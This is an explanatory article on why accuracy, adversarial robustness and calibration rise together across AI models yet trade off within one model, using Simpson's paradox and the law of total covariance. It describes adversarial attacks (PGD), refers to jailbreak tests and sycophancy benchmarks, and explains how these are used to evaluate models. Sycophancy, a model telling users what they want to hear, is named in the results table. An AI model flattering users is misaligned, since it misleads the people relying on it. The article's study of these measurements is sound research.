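# Why safety properties can improve together across AI models yet trade off within one model

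## Accuracy, robustness and calibration, and two ways to compare models

Researchers judge machine-learning models partly by their accuracy, robustness and calibration. Accuracy is how often a model is right on ordinary inputs. Robustness is how well it performs when someone alters the inputs to make it fail, and calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Larger and better-trained models often do better on all three. But when engineers raise one of these scores in a single model, another often drops. Reconciling these findings matters for AI safety, because a safety score that rises merely because models get bigger is poor evidence of safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use that term for presenting general capability gains as safety progress.

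### One case with both patterns

Both findings appear in a small set of image classifiers. Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained three networks of different sizes on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ResNet-18 has 18 layers, ResNet-50 has 50, and Wide ResNet-50-2 is a ResNet-50 with layers twice as wide. They trained each network several times, changing only the strength of the attacker it faced in training. That strength, ε (epsilon), is the most the attacker may change any pixel value. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, an ε of 4/255 allows a shift of four brightness levels out of 255, which a person would hardly notice.

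Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues later tested the three networks from the 4/255 runs for *RobustBench*, their public benchmark of attack-resistant classifiers, using a standard attack of the same strength. The last column of the table shows their results, and the other columns show the accuracy Salman's group measured on unaltered photographs, all in percentages.

| Network | Clean accuracy, no attacker in training | Clean, ε = 1/255 | Clean, ε = 4/255 | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 4/255 |
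|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79 | 63.46 | 52.49 | 42.11 | 25.32 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80 | 72.05 | 63.86 | 54.53 | 34.96 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 76.97 | 74.65 | 68.41 | 60.82 | 38.14 |

Down any column, the bigger network wins, on ordinary photographs and on attacked ones. Along any row, from left to right across the clean scores, a stronger attacker in training costs accuracy, and it does so in all three networks. The sacrifice does buy something. Croce and colleagues also list a ResNet-50 that never met an attacker in training: it gets 76.52% of clean photographs right and 0.00% of attacked ones, against 64.02% and 34.96% for the ResNet-50 trained at 4/255. (Their clean figures differ from those in the table by less than one point, and they warn that such values shift a little with software versions.)

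### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an adversary may alter each input within a stated limit.

The limit consists of a way of measuring distance and a maximum distance ε. The table uses the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The other common choice, ℓ2, is the straight-line length of the whole change, so a large change to a few pixels can count the same as a small change to many. Neither covers everything an attacker might do. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) mention rotations and smooth distortions as alternatives, and say that the right set of changes depends on the field of application. Resistance to one kind of change also need not carry over to another.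 On small pictures with heavy synthetic fog, Croce and colleagues found that an ordinary network scored 74.4%, while three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored between 22% and 39%, although such training does help on average over many kinds of corruption.

Robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it. Testers can't check every permitted alteration of a photograph, so they run an attack and count the photographs the network still classifies correctly. A weak attack misses some alterations that would fool the network, which makes the measured accuracy too high. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured one network's accuracy at 56.1% against a single-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack with the same ε. Most recent work therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.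 Its results are still upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, but they are comparable with one another.

### Adversarial training as an optimisation problem

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network's answer for an input x strays from the correct label y. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that average. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over alterations. For a training set of N examples it comes to this:

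$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i;\ \theta)$$

Here δᵢ is the alteration made to the i-th input, and 𝒮 is the set of permitted alterations, such as those that change no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the alteration that does the most damage given the current weights. Training solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep even this worst-case damage small.

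The inner problem can't be solved exactly in reasonable time for a deep network, so Mądry's group approximated the solution with projected gradient descent, or PGD. PGD starts at a random point within the permitted range around the photograph. It changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, moves any pixel that has left the range back into it, and repeats. Training then updates the weights as usual, using the altered photograph instead of the original. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that such an update moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss in the outer problem. Real networks are not smooth enough to meet the theorem's conditions, but the loss on attacked inputs does fall steadily during training, which is the practical case for the method.

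When ε is zero, no alteration is permitted and the problem is ordinary training. Increasing ε enlarges 𝒮, and for any given weights the maximum over a larger set is the same or higher, so the network faces a harder task. The unaltered photograph is always among the permitted versions, but the objective counts only the worst version, so a network gets no extra credit for doing better on the original. The objective therefore includes nothing that protects clean accuracy, though this does not prove that clean accuracy must fall.

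### Splitting robust error in two

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity that makes the accounting simple:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Clean error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that some permitted alteration would flip, which happens when the input lies within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. Robust error is the sum of the two. This holds without any assumption about the network, because every input is either wrong already, right until a permitted alteration flips it, or right under every permitted alteration. Robust error counts the first two groups, so robust accuracy is clean accuracy minus boundary error.

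Subtraction of the benchmark's own figures shows that size and adversarial training work on different terms. When ordinary training gives way to adversarial training at 4/255 in ResNet-50, boundary error falls from 76.5 points to 29.1, while clean error rises by 12.5. The network becomes more robust because far fewer of its correct answers are within the attacker's reach. From ResNet-18 to Wide ResNet-50-2, both trained at 4/255, boundary error does not fall at all; it goes up slightly, from 27.6 points to 30.3. The larger network is more robust because its clean error is 15.5 points lower, which more than covers the difference. (An attack that misses some weaknesses understates boundary error, so these are estimates from below.)

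The identity by itself does not imply a trade-off, since both terms on the right could fall together. Zhang's group used it to build a training method, TRADES, that lets an engineer set the balance between them. Its objective has one term that penalises wrong answers on clean inputs and another that penalises any difference between the outputs for an input and for its worst permitted alteration. A weight, which later papers usually write as β, sets how much the second term counts. As with ε, an engineer can change β without changing the size of the network.

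### Calibration

A classifier usually gives a confidence between 0 and 1 with its answer. In the standard example, given in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a calibrated model should get 80 out of 100 predictions right when it makes each with confidence 0.8. A model is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are right at every level of confidence.

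The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the total number of predictions and |B_m| is the number in bin m. Suppose model A makes 100 predictions. In 60 of them its confidence is 0.95 and it gets 51 right, so its accuracy is 0.85 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. In the other 40 its confidence is 0.65 and it gets 24 right, so its accuracy is 0.60 and the gap is 0.05. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, and its overall accuracy is 75%. Model B states a confidence of 0.55 every time and gets 55 of 100 right, so its ECE is zero.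 Model B is better calibrated than model A despite being much less accurate, so calibration is separate from accuracy and doesn't by itself make a model useful.

Two related measures are common in this literature. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. Lower is better for both.

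Ren and colleagues point out that the Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a "refinement" term that shrinks as the model becomes highly accurate. In the simple version that scores only the confidence in the chosen answer, model A has a calibration part of 0.007 and a refinement part of 0.173, for a total of 0.18. Model B has a calibration part of zero and a refinement part of 0.248. A therefore has the better Brier score, even though B has the lower ECE and RMS calibration error. If a researcher adjusts one finished model's confidences without changing its answers, accuracy stays fixed and the Brier score can isolate calibration well enough, but across models of very different accuracy it mostly tracks accuracy.

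### What counts as a data point

Researchers who plot one score against another have to decide what each dot represents, and they have used at least four kinds of dots in published work.

A dot can represent a released model, as in the tables of Croce and colleagues. These models differ simultaneously in architecture, amount of data, training method, year of publication and the skill of the team. A dot can also represent one size of model from a family trained with the same recipe, like the entries in a column of the table above. Guo and colleagues plotted networks of increasing depth and width and found that the bigger ones tended to be more accurate but worse calibrated. This was an early sign that the scores do not always improve together.

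In a third kind of plot, each dot is one training setting, such as one value of ε or β, with the architecture fixed. Each row of the table is also one such setting. In the last kind, each dot is a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through a single training run. Scores can move in different directions even within one run. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training, error on attacked test images fell after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each update), then rose as training continued.

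An across-model correlation is the correlation of two scores over a set of models that people happened to build, with each model as one data point. A within-model trade-off occurs when a change in training, at fixed architecture and size, improves one score and worsens another. The two relationships can have opposite signs, so scores that rise together across models can still trade off within one model. The general form of this reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

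The relationship a plot shows between accuracy and robustness also depends on which models it includes. In the table, the Wide ResNet-50-2 trained at 8/255 has lower clean accuracy than the ResNet-18 trained at 1/255 (60.82% against 63.46%), but is almost certainly harder to fool with an 8/255 attack. A survey of large, heavily hardened networks and small, lightly hardened ones would therefore show robustness falling as clean accuracy rose. If all the networks were hardened to the same degree, the survey would show robustness rising with clean accuracy.

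Even the size of the accuracy loss from robustness depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 released robust models with that of ordinary models. On ImageNet, the robust models averaged 17.9 points below the best ordinary model on record, 9.5 below the median one, and 8.5 below an ordinary model of the same architecture. Only the last figure comes close to measuring the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, and it still compares models that different teams trained with different recipes.

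### Moving along a frontier and moving the frontier

For a given model size, data and compute, the frontier is the set of best attainable pairs of clean and robust accuracy, where neither score can rise unless the other falls. An engineer who adjusts a setting on a well-tuned model moves along the frontier. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent example on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Increasing the TRADES weight from 3 to 9 in one network lowered clean accuracy from 84.9% to 82.4% and raised robust accuracy from 47.5% to 49.9%, though the 84.9% figure varied a good deal between runs. With plain adversarial training, a deeper and wider network beat the smaller one on both scores, as happens when the frontier moves.

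There is a geometric reason to expect the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to depend on model size. Mądry and colleagues observe that a simple boundary may be enough to separate two sets of points, while separating the boxes of permitted alterations around those points can require a much more complicated one. A small network may not be able to represent that boundary. In their experiments, some small networks trained against a strong attacker assigned every input to the same class, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

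The rate at which accuracy is traded for robustness varies along a frontier. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) extracts frontiers for several tasks by keeping only the points that no other point beats on both scores. Its curves are nearly flat for CIFAR-10 and steep for harder tasks, such as telling 200 species of bird apart. Far along the curve, a small gain in robustness can come with a large loss of accuracy. In one comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), using a stronger attacker late in training raised robust accuracy by 0.2 percentage points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.5.

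Frontiers of this kind show only the best results found so far. The true frontier is unknown, and a better method can move the measured one outward. *MemLoss* (2025), for example, traces a curve for TRADES by varying β, then reuses adversarial examples from earlier in training and gets higher robust accuracy at similar clean accuracy, with no increase in network size. A new method that improves both scores at fixed size does not refute the trade-off, because the earlier model may have had room to improve on both, and the trade-off would apply only at the true frontier.

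## How a positive correlation and a trade-off can both hold

Making a network bigger can move the trade-off frontier, while changing a training setting moves the network along it. Surveys of released models mix these two effects because the models differ in both size and training settings. Statisticians have known since the nineteenth century that mixing groups can hide or reverse a correlation, and simple algebra is enough to work out when this will happen with networks.

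### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox is an association in pooled data that vanishes or reverses within every subgroup. An association can also hold within each subgroup but be absent from the pooled data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) introduces the subject with an example of this second kind, using numbers from Edward Simpson's 1951 paper for 52 patients, some of whom received a medical treatment. Half of the treated patients recovered (20 of 40), as did half of the untreated ones (6 of 12), so the treatment appears to make no difference. But treated patients recovered more often than untreated patients among both the men (8 of 13 against 4 of 7, or 62% against 57%) and the women (12 of 27 against 2 of 5, or 44% against 40%).

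Men recovered more often than women whether or not they were treated, but most of the treated patients were women and most of the untreated were men. The overall recovery rate for treated patients is therefore close to the women's lower rate, and the overall rate for untreated patients is closer to the men's higher one. This exactly cancels the treatment's benefit, so the two overall rates are equal.

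Karl Pearson described the phenomenon in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903, though it got its name from Simpson's paper. Pearson and Yule wrote about correlations that disappear once a statistical model includes another variable. For example, people who sleep in their clothes are more likely to wake with a headache, but the link disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before. A correlation can also reverse. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China, yet within every age group it was higher in China.

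When there are two groups, a reversal can occur only if the grouping attribute is related to both of the variables under study, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In Simpson's example, sex is related to both recovery and treatment. If doctors had treated the same proportion of men as of women, the benefit would have appeared in the pooled figures. For networks, the natural grouping attribute is scale, which meets this condition wherever larger networks have both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy.

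In simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, which the encyclopedia also reports, the chance of a reversal was no more than about 3% when the numbers in the table were random. That figure is a poor guide to surveys of models, where the scores are far from random because scale pushes many of them in the same direction and engineers often push them in opposite directions.

### The law of total covariance

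Simpson's example counts recoveries, but accuracy and robustness are continuous scores, and the usual measure of association between continuous scores is covariance. To compute it, one subtracts the average from each model's value on each score, multiplies the two differences, and averages the products over all models. The covariance is positive if models above average on one score tend to be above average on the other. Dividing it by the product of the two scores' standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

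Let X be clean accuracy, Y robust accuracy, and G the size group to which a model belongs. The law of total covariance splits the pooled covariance in two:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y\mid G)\bigr]}_{\text{within groups}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[X\mid G],\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid G]\bigr)}_{\text{between groups}}$$

The within-group term is the average of the covariances computed separately among models of each size. It shows how the two scores vary together when training changes and size does not. The between-group term is the covariance computed after replacing each model's scores with the averages for its size. It shows whether sizes that do well on one score also do well on the other.

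To prove this, we write each score as the average for the model's size plus the model's own deviation from that average, then multiply out. The products that pair an average with a deviation cancel because the deviations within each size add up to zero, leaving the two terms above. Like the split of robust error into clean error and boundary error, this is an identity, so it holds for any set of models.

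If the two properties trade off at every model size, the within-group term is negative. If larger models are better on both properties, the between-group term is positive. The pooled covariance is the sum of these terms, so its sign depends on which is larger in magnitude.

### A model with one number for scale and one for training

The simplest model that contains both patterns gives each network two numbers, c and t. Scale sets c, which helps both scores equally. The training setting sets t, which helps clean accuracy and hurts robust accuracy by the same amount:

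$$\text{clean}=70+c+t,\qquad \text{robust}=40+c-t$$

Everything is in percentage points. A high t means light hardening against attack and a low t means heavy hardening. Suppose also that c and t are independent, so that large networks are no more and no less hardened than small ones. The constants 70 and 40 don't affect the covariance, which is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(c+t,\;c-t)=\operatorname{Var}(c)-\operatorname{Var}(t)$$

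because the two cross terms cancel. The variance of each score is Var(c) + Var(t), so the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(c)-\operatorname{Var}(t)}{\operatorname{Var}(c)+\operatorname{Var}(t)}$$

In the language of the law of total covariance, Var(c) is the between-group term and −Var(t) is the within-group term.

Now suppose that engineers train networks of five sizes, each at three settings. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

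| Scale | t = −4 | t = 0 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 66 / 44 | 70 / 40 | 74 / 36 |
| c = 2 | 68 / 46 | 72 / 42 | 76 / 38 |
| c = 4 | 70 / 48 | 74 / 44 | 78 / 40 |
| c = 10 | 76 / 54 | 80 / 50 | 84 / 46 |
| c = 20 | 86 / 64 | 90 / 60 | 94 / 56 |

Along each row, robust accuracy falls by exactly one point for every point of clean accuracy gained, so the correlation within each size is −1. Both scores rise down each column.

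One researcher surveys the nine networks with c equal to 0, 10 or 20. The variance of c is 66.7 and the variance of t is 10.7, so the covariance is 56 and the correlation is 56/77.3, or about +0.72. A second researcher surveys the nine with c equal to 0, 2 or 4. The variance of c is 2.7 and the variance of t is still 10.7, so the covariance is −8 and the correlation is −0.6. Both researchers measured every network correctly, but they found opposite signs because the first sampled a wide range of sizes and the second a narrow one.

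Because the two scores have equal variance here, the slope of the best-fitting line equals the correlation. On the first researcher's plot, an extra point of clean accuracy goes with 0.72 more points of robust accuracy. An engineer couldn't use that figure to predict the effect of changing a model. Enlarging a network enough to gain a point of clean accuracy also adds a point of robust accuracy, but gaining that point by changing the training setting lowers robust accuracy by a point. The 0.72 is a weighted average of these two effects, and the weights depend on which models were surveyed.

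The second researcher gets the right sign but underestimates the trade-off, since the slope on that plot is −0.6 and the true slope is −1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an amalgamation paradox, which occurs when the pooled association lies outside the range of the subgroup associations, whether or not the sign changes. If c takes the values 0, 4 and 8, the two variances are equal and the correlation is exactly zero, so two strong effects that cancel out can produce a flat scatter plot.

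### How realistic the model is

Some real results come close to the assumption that scale and training each move the two scores by similar amounts. When Salman's group trained both networks at 4/255, the Wide ResNet-50-2 scored 15.9 points higher than the ResNet-18 on clean accuracy and 12.8 points higher on robust accuracy. In Ye and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a higher TRADES weight lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 2.4. With effects of these sizes, a survey of several network sizes would show a strong positive correlation.

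Changing the strength of the attacker in training has a larger effect. The variance in clean accuracy across the nine networks that Salman's group hardened can be split, like a covariance, into about 41 squared percentage points between sizes and 53 within sizes, so the training setting matters slightly more than the size. If robust accuracy behaved as it does in the model, the correlation across the nine networks would be about −0.13. Without the three networks trained at 8/255, the variances would be 33 between sizes and 19 within sizes, and the correlation would be about +0.27. These correlations are only illustrative, because the benchmark figures include robust accuracy for just three of the nine networks, but they suggest that including or excluding one training setting could change the sign.

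In practice the trade-off is often far from one for one. If a unit of c adds γ points of robust accuracy, and each point of clean accuracy gained through training lowers robust accuracy by κ points, the covariance becomes γVar(c) − κVar(t). In the comparison where a stronger attacker late in training raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.5, κ is only about 0.04. With that κ, and γ left at 1, the second researcher's narrow survey would show a correlation of about +0.37 instead of −0.6. When a small gain in robust accuracy requires a large loss of clean accuracy, a pooled correlation barely reflects the trade-off. The trade-off shows more clearly as κ rises. At κ = 5, the same survey would give about −0.85.

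The same formula covers cases where scale helps one score and hurts the other. Calibration is an example, if we reverse the sign of ECE so that higher is better. Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks tended to be more accurate but worse calibrated, so γ is negative. If training also trades the scores off, both terms are negative and no choice of models will produce a positive correlation. Simpson's paradox can reconcile a trade-off at fixed size with scores that rise together across sizes, so it does not apply here.

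In the one-for-one model, the covariance is Var(c) − Var(t) even when c and t are related, because the cross terms cancel. The relationship changes only the size of the correlation. In an extreme case, t equals −2c across a whole survey, so bigger networks are much more heavily hardened. Clean accuracy is then 70 − c and robust accuracy is 40 + 3c, which gives a correlation of −1. At any fixed training setting, a bigger network would still be better on both scores.

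A correlation of +0.72 is also what one would get with no trade-off at all. Let c vary as in the first survey, remove t, and add to each score its own independent random variation with a standard deviation of about five points. The pooled correlation is again +0.72, but now engineers could raise clean accuracy at fixed size without losing any robustness. So the model shows that a positive correlation and a trade-off are compatible, but a positive correlation is no evidence for the trade-off, or against it. To find out whether one exists, somebody has to change the training and hold the size fixed. (Statisticians have regression methods that estimate the within-group and between-group relationships separately, but these too need several training settings at each size.)

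### Acquisition and allocation in biology

Biologists ran into the same problem with animals. Food that a bird turns into eggs can't also go into maintaining its own body, so reproduction should reduce survival. But researchers have had great difficulty finding this trade-off in wild populations, where animals that reproduce more also often survive better. In 1986 van Noordwijk and de Jong explained that individuals differ both in how they divide their resources and in how much they have to divide. Similarly, money a household spends on a house isn't available for a car, yet people with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars because they have more to spend.

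*Detecting context-dependence in the expression of life history tradeoffs* (Bliard, Martin and colleagues) calls this an ecological version of Simpson's paradox. Biologists call the amount of resources an animal obtains acquisition, and how it divides them allocation. Acquisition corresponds to c in the model of networks, and allocation to t. According to the summary of the 1986 argument in *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* (Pilakouta, Hanlon and Smiseth, 2024), traits correlate positively across individuals when acquisition varies more than allocation, and negatively when allocation varies more.

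That rule of thumb is looser than the mathematics behind it. Say an animal acquires an amount A and puts a fraction B of it into reproduction. Reproduction then gets AB and survival gets A(1 − B). If A and B are independent, with means μ_A and μ_B and variances σ_A² and σ_B², the covariance of the two is

$$\mu_B(1-\mu_B)\,\sigma_A^2\;-\;\sigma_B^2\,(\mu_A^2+\sigma_A^2)$$

The average amount acquired appears in the second term, so comparing the two variances isn't enough to predict the covariance's sign. Suppose that animals put half their resources into reproduction on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that the standard deviation of acquisition is 2 units. If they acquire 10 units on average, the covariance is −1.34 and the trade-off is visible. If they acquire only 5 units on average, it is +0.35 and the trade-off is hidden, though neither variance has changed. The sign depends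 roughly on how much acquisition and allocation each vary relative to their own averages. Biologists have at times misread the equation, which led to wrong predictions and faulty tests.

Later work also relaxed the assumptions. Bliard and colleagues note that acquisition and allocation may not be independent, for instance if well-fed animals divide their resources differently from hungry ones. Animals also divide resources among many more than two traits, often in stages, so some pairs of traits need not trade off at all. The trade-off may also depend on conditions. Biologists found no trade-off in captive animals of several species that could eat as much as they liked. Among the Soay sheep of Scotland, the trade-off between breeding and other traits has been clearest in crowded populations and after harsh winters. The c-and-t model leaves out this dependence on conditions, since t has the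 same effect at every size.

The best test of the basic idea is to compare natural differences with experimental ones. Birds suit this well because researchers can add chicks to a nest and see whether the parents survive the year. In *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis*, Winder, Simons and Burke (2025) combined 58 estimates from experiments of this kind with 20 from studies that observed natural clutches. They measured clutch size as a proportion, because one more chick is a heavier burden in a nest of two than in a nest of eleven. Parents with naturally larger clutches survived better (an effect of +0.39 on the log odds of survival), while parents whose clutches were experimentally enlarged survived worse (−0.27).

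This is close to what the 1986 argument predicts, but it isn't strong evidence of a large cost. Measured per egg, neither effect was distinguishable from zero on its own, although the difference between them was. The two sets of estimates also come from separate studies of different birds. Birds may also lay fewer eggs in the year before they die, which could explain the positive association in natural clutches. Winder and colleagues conclude that the cost of reproduction is too small to explain why clutch sizes vary within a species. They think it becomes substantial only when an experiment pushes parents beyond the range seen in their species.

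The sign changes again in comparisons between species, where those that produce more young tend to live shorter lives. So the association between number of young and lifespan is negative between species, positive between individuals of one species and negative in experiments on individuals. Researchers who pool machine-learning models also have to choose a level of comparison, since they could group the models by size, by architecture or by the team that built them.

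A positive correlation can also hide a trade-off with a third trait left out of the comparison. Pilakouta and colleagues considered this possibility in burying beetles, which raise their larvae on the carcasses of small animals. If beetles that spend more time feeding their larvae also spend more time guarding them, they may be in better condition, or they may be sacrificing future broods for this one. Because the second explanation would mean that beetles giving more care survive less well afterwards, the researchers also recorded how long the parents lived. Parents that cared for their brood for longer also lived longer, which suggests better condition. But the amount of care observed in a single half-hour session had no clear relation to lifespan, so the evidence is mixed. Accuracy and robustness could likewise rise together across networks because some engineers gave up something else,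 such as calibration or speed.

Biologists have also worked out when a pooled correlation is most likely to mislead. The law of total covariance has a version for correlations, which Bliard and colleagues use for studies that measure each animal only once under given conditions:

$$r=r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{b_X b_Y}+r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-b_X)(1-b_Y)}$$

Here b_X and b_Y are the shares of the variance in each trait that come from lasting differences between individuals. When the correlations between and within individuals have opposite signs, the pooled correlation is a poor guide to whichever level has less of the variance. In surveys of networks of many sizes, most of the variance lies between sizes, so the pooled correlation is a poor guide to what happens within a single size. In the first researcher's survey, 86% of the variance in each score lies between sizes, and the formula gives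 0.86 − 0.14, or +0.72.

With only one measurement per animal, researchers can compute r but can't separate its two parts. Surveys of released models often have the same problem, because a team usually releases one finished model of a given size and not the other versions.

### A reversal among contest networks

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found a clear reversal in a collection of real networks. Contest entrants had to devise a way to predict how well an image classifier would do on new pictures. The organisers supplied 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They divided each set into groups of networks with the same number of layers (depth). Networks within a group differed only in training choices, such as batch size and weight decay, and sometimes in layer width. The data therefore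 had the same structure as the c-and-t table, with depth in place of scale.

Martin and Mahoney compared two kinds of measure for predicting clean accuracy on new pictures, which they call test accuracy, from the weights alone. The first, the log spectral norm, describes how large the weights are. It is the logarithm of the square of the most that a layer's weight matrix can stretch an input, averaged over layers. Results in statistical learning theory limit a network's error in terms of its norms, which suggests that smaller values should go with better networks. The second measure, alpha, describes the shape of the weights' distribution. Each layer's weight matrix yields a set of numbers called eigenvalues, and in well-trained networks a few are usually much larger than the rest. Alpha is the rate at which large eigenvalues become rarer as their size increases, averaged over layers. In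 the theory that Martin and Mahoney favour, lower values of alpha should go with better networks.

Across all the networks trained on house numbers, those with smaller norms had higher test accuracy, as learning theory suggests. But among networks of the same depth, those with larger norms tended to be more accurate. Lower alpha went with higher accuracy at each depth, but with lower accuracy when all depths were pooled. A researcher who saw only the pooled plot would have taken it as support for the norm and evidence against alpha, and would have chosen the wrong measure for deciding how to train a network of a given depth.

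The reversal did not appear in the CIFAR-10 set, where the pooled trends had the same direction as the trends within each depth. Among the house-number networks, it was less clear in one depth group, which Martin and Mahoney suspect was overtrained, and some of the fitted trends were weak. They found the reversal unexpectedly while trying to understand why another of their measures worked well, so the finding is exploratory and did not test a prediction made in advance.

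The study documents a case in which changing the depth and changing the training produced opposite patterns in the same set of networks. It doesn't show that robustness or calibration behaves this way, because both measures predict generalization, which is how well a network does on new data of the same kind, and neither is a safety property.

Martin and Mahoney also found that one of their older measures, alpha-hat, avoided the reversal. It multiplies each layer's alpha by the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue and adds up the results. For the house-number networks, alpha-hat had the same relationship with test accuracy within each depth as in the pooled data. They think this explains why alpha-hat had earlier ranked hundreds of published models well, though the models differed in both architecture and training.

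## Surveys of released models: when the scores rise together and when they do not

The easiest way to find out whether safety improves with capability is to test models that already exist. Researchers have done this many times, and the correlations they report range from almost +1 to about −0.9. Some of that spread reflects real differences between safety properties, but much of it comes from how researchers score a property and which models they include.

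### Turning twelve benchmarks into one capability score

Ren and colleagues wanted to know how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability, so they first needed a single number for capability. They tested 26 chat models and 27 base models (language models before post-training) on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, language understanding, reasoning and mathematics. One of the twelve is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They then took four steps, separately for chat and base models:

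1. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This stops a benchmark from dominating just because its scores are widely spread.
2. They found the table's first principal component. This is a set of twelve weights, whose squares add up to 1, chosen so that the weighted sum of a model's scores varies as much as possible from model to model.
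3. They computed that weighted sum for each model and called it the capabilities score.
4. They turned each safety benchmark so that a higher score means safer, and computed its Spearman correlation with the capabilities score across models.

The first principal component captured 70.8% of the variance in the twelve benchmarks for chat models and 78.3% for base models, so one number summarises them fairly well. Scores on this component ranged from −7.56 for the half-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen-1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. If all twelve weights were equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5.

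Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models. If dᵢ is the difference between model i's rank on one score and its rank on the other, and there are n models with no ties, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the correlation between the two rankings is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ren and colleagues write this correlation as 80%. For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. They call correlations below 40% low.

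They also correlated each safety benchmark with training compute, which they could obtain or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. These correlations were usually close to those with capability, because capability itself correlates strongly with compute (96.5% among base models).

For image classifiers, the paper measures capability by accuracy on ImageNet instead of the twelve benchmarks. The number of networks is not entirely clear, because the main text gives 63 adversarially trained networks and 44 standard ones, while the appendix lists 64 networks for the gradient-based attack, 63 standard networks for a test called ImageNet-A, and 27 for calibration.

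### The same property, two different answers

For several properties, Ren and colleagues found one test where scores rise with capability and another where they do not. The language results in the table are for chat models.

| Property | Test that rises with capability | Correlation | Test that does not | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, image classifiers | ImageNet-A | 97.9% | PGD attack, ε = 8/255 | −41.8% |
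| Robustness, language models | ANLI | 81.5% | Three jailbreak tests | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Calibration, image classifiers | Brier score | 98.5% | RMS calibration error | 15.2% |
| Calibration, language models | Brier score | 95.5% | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Ethics, language models | ETHICS (moral knowledge) | 82.2% | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | −66.8% |
| Bias, language models | BBQ, questions with a clear answer | 76.8% | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |

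ImageNet-A and ANLI are fixed collections of hard examples. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. ANLI contains questions about whether one sentence follows from another, which people wrote to fool the best language models of the time. Newer models have largely overcome those weaknesses by becoming better in general. PGD and the jailbreak tests instead involve an attack meant to make a model fail, and greater capability did not help against these attacks.

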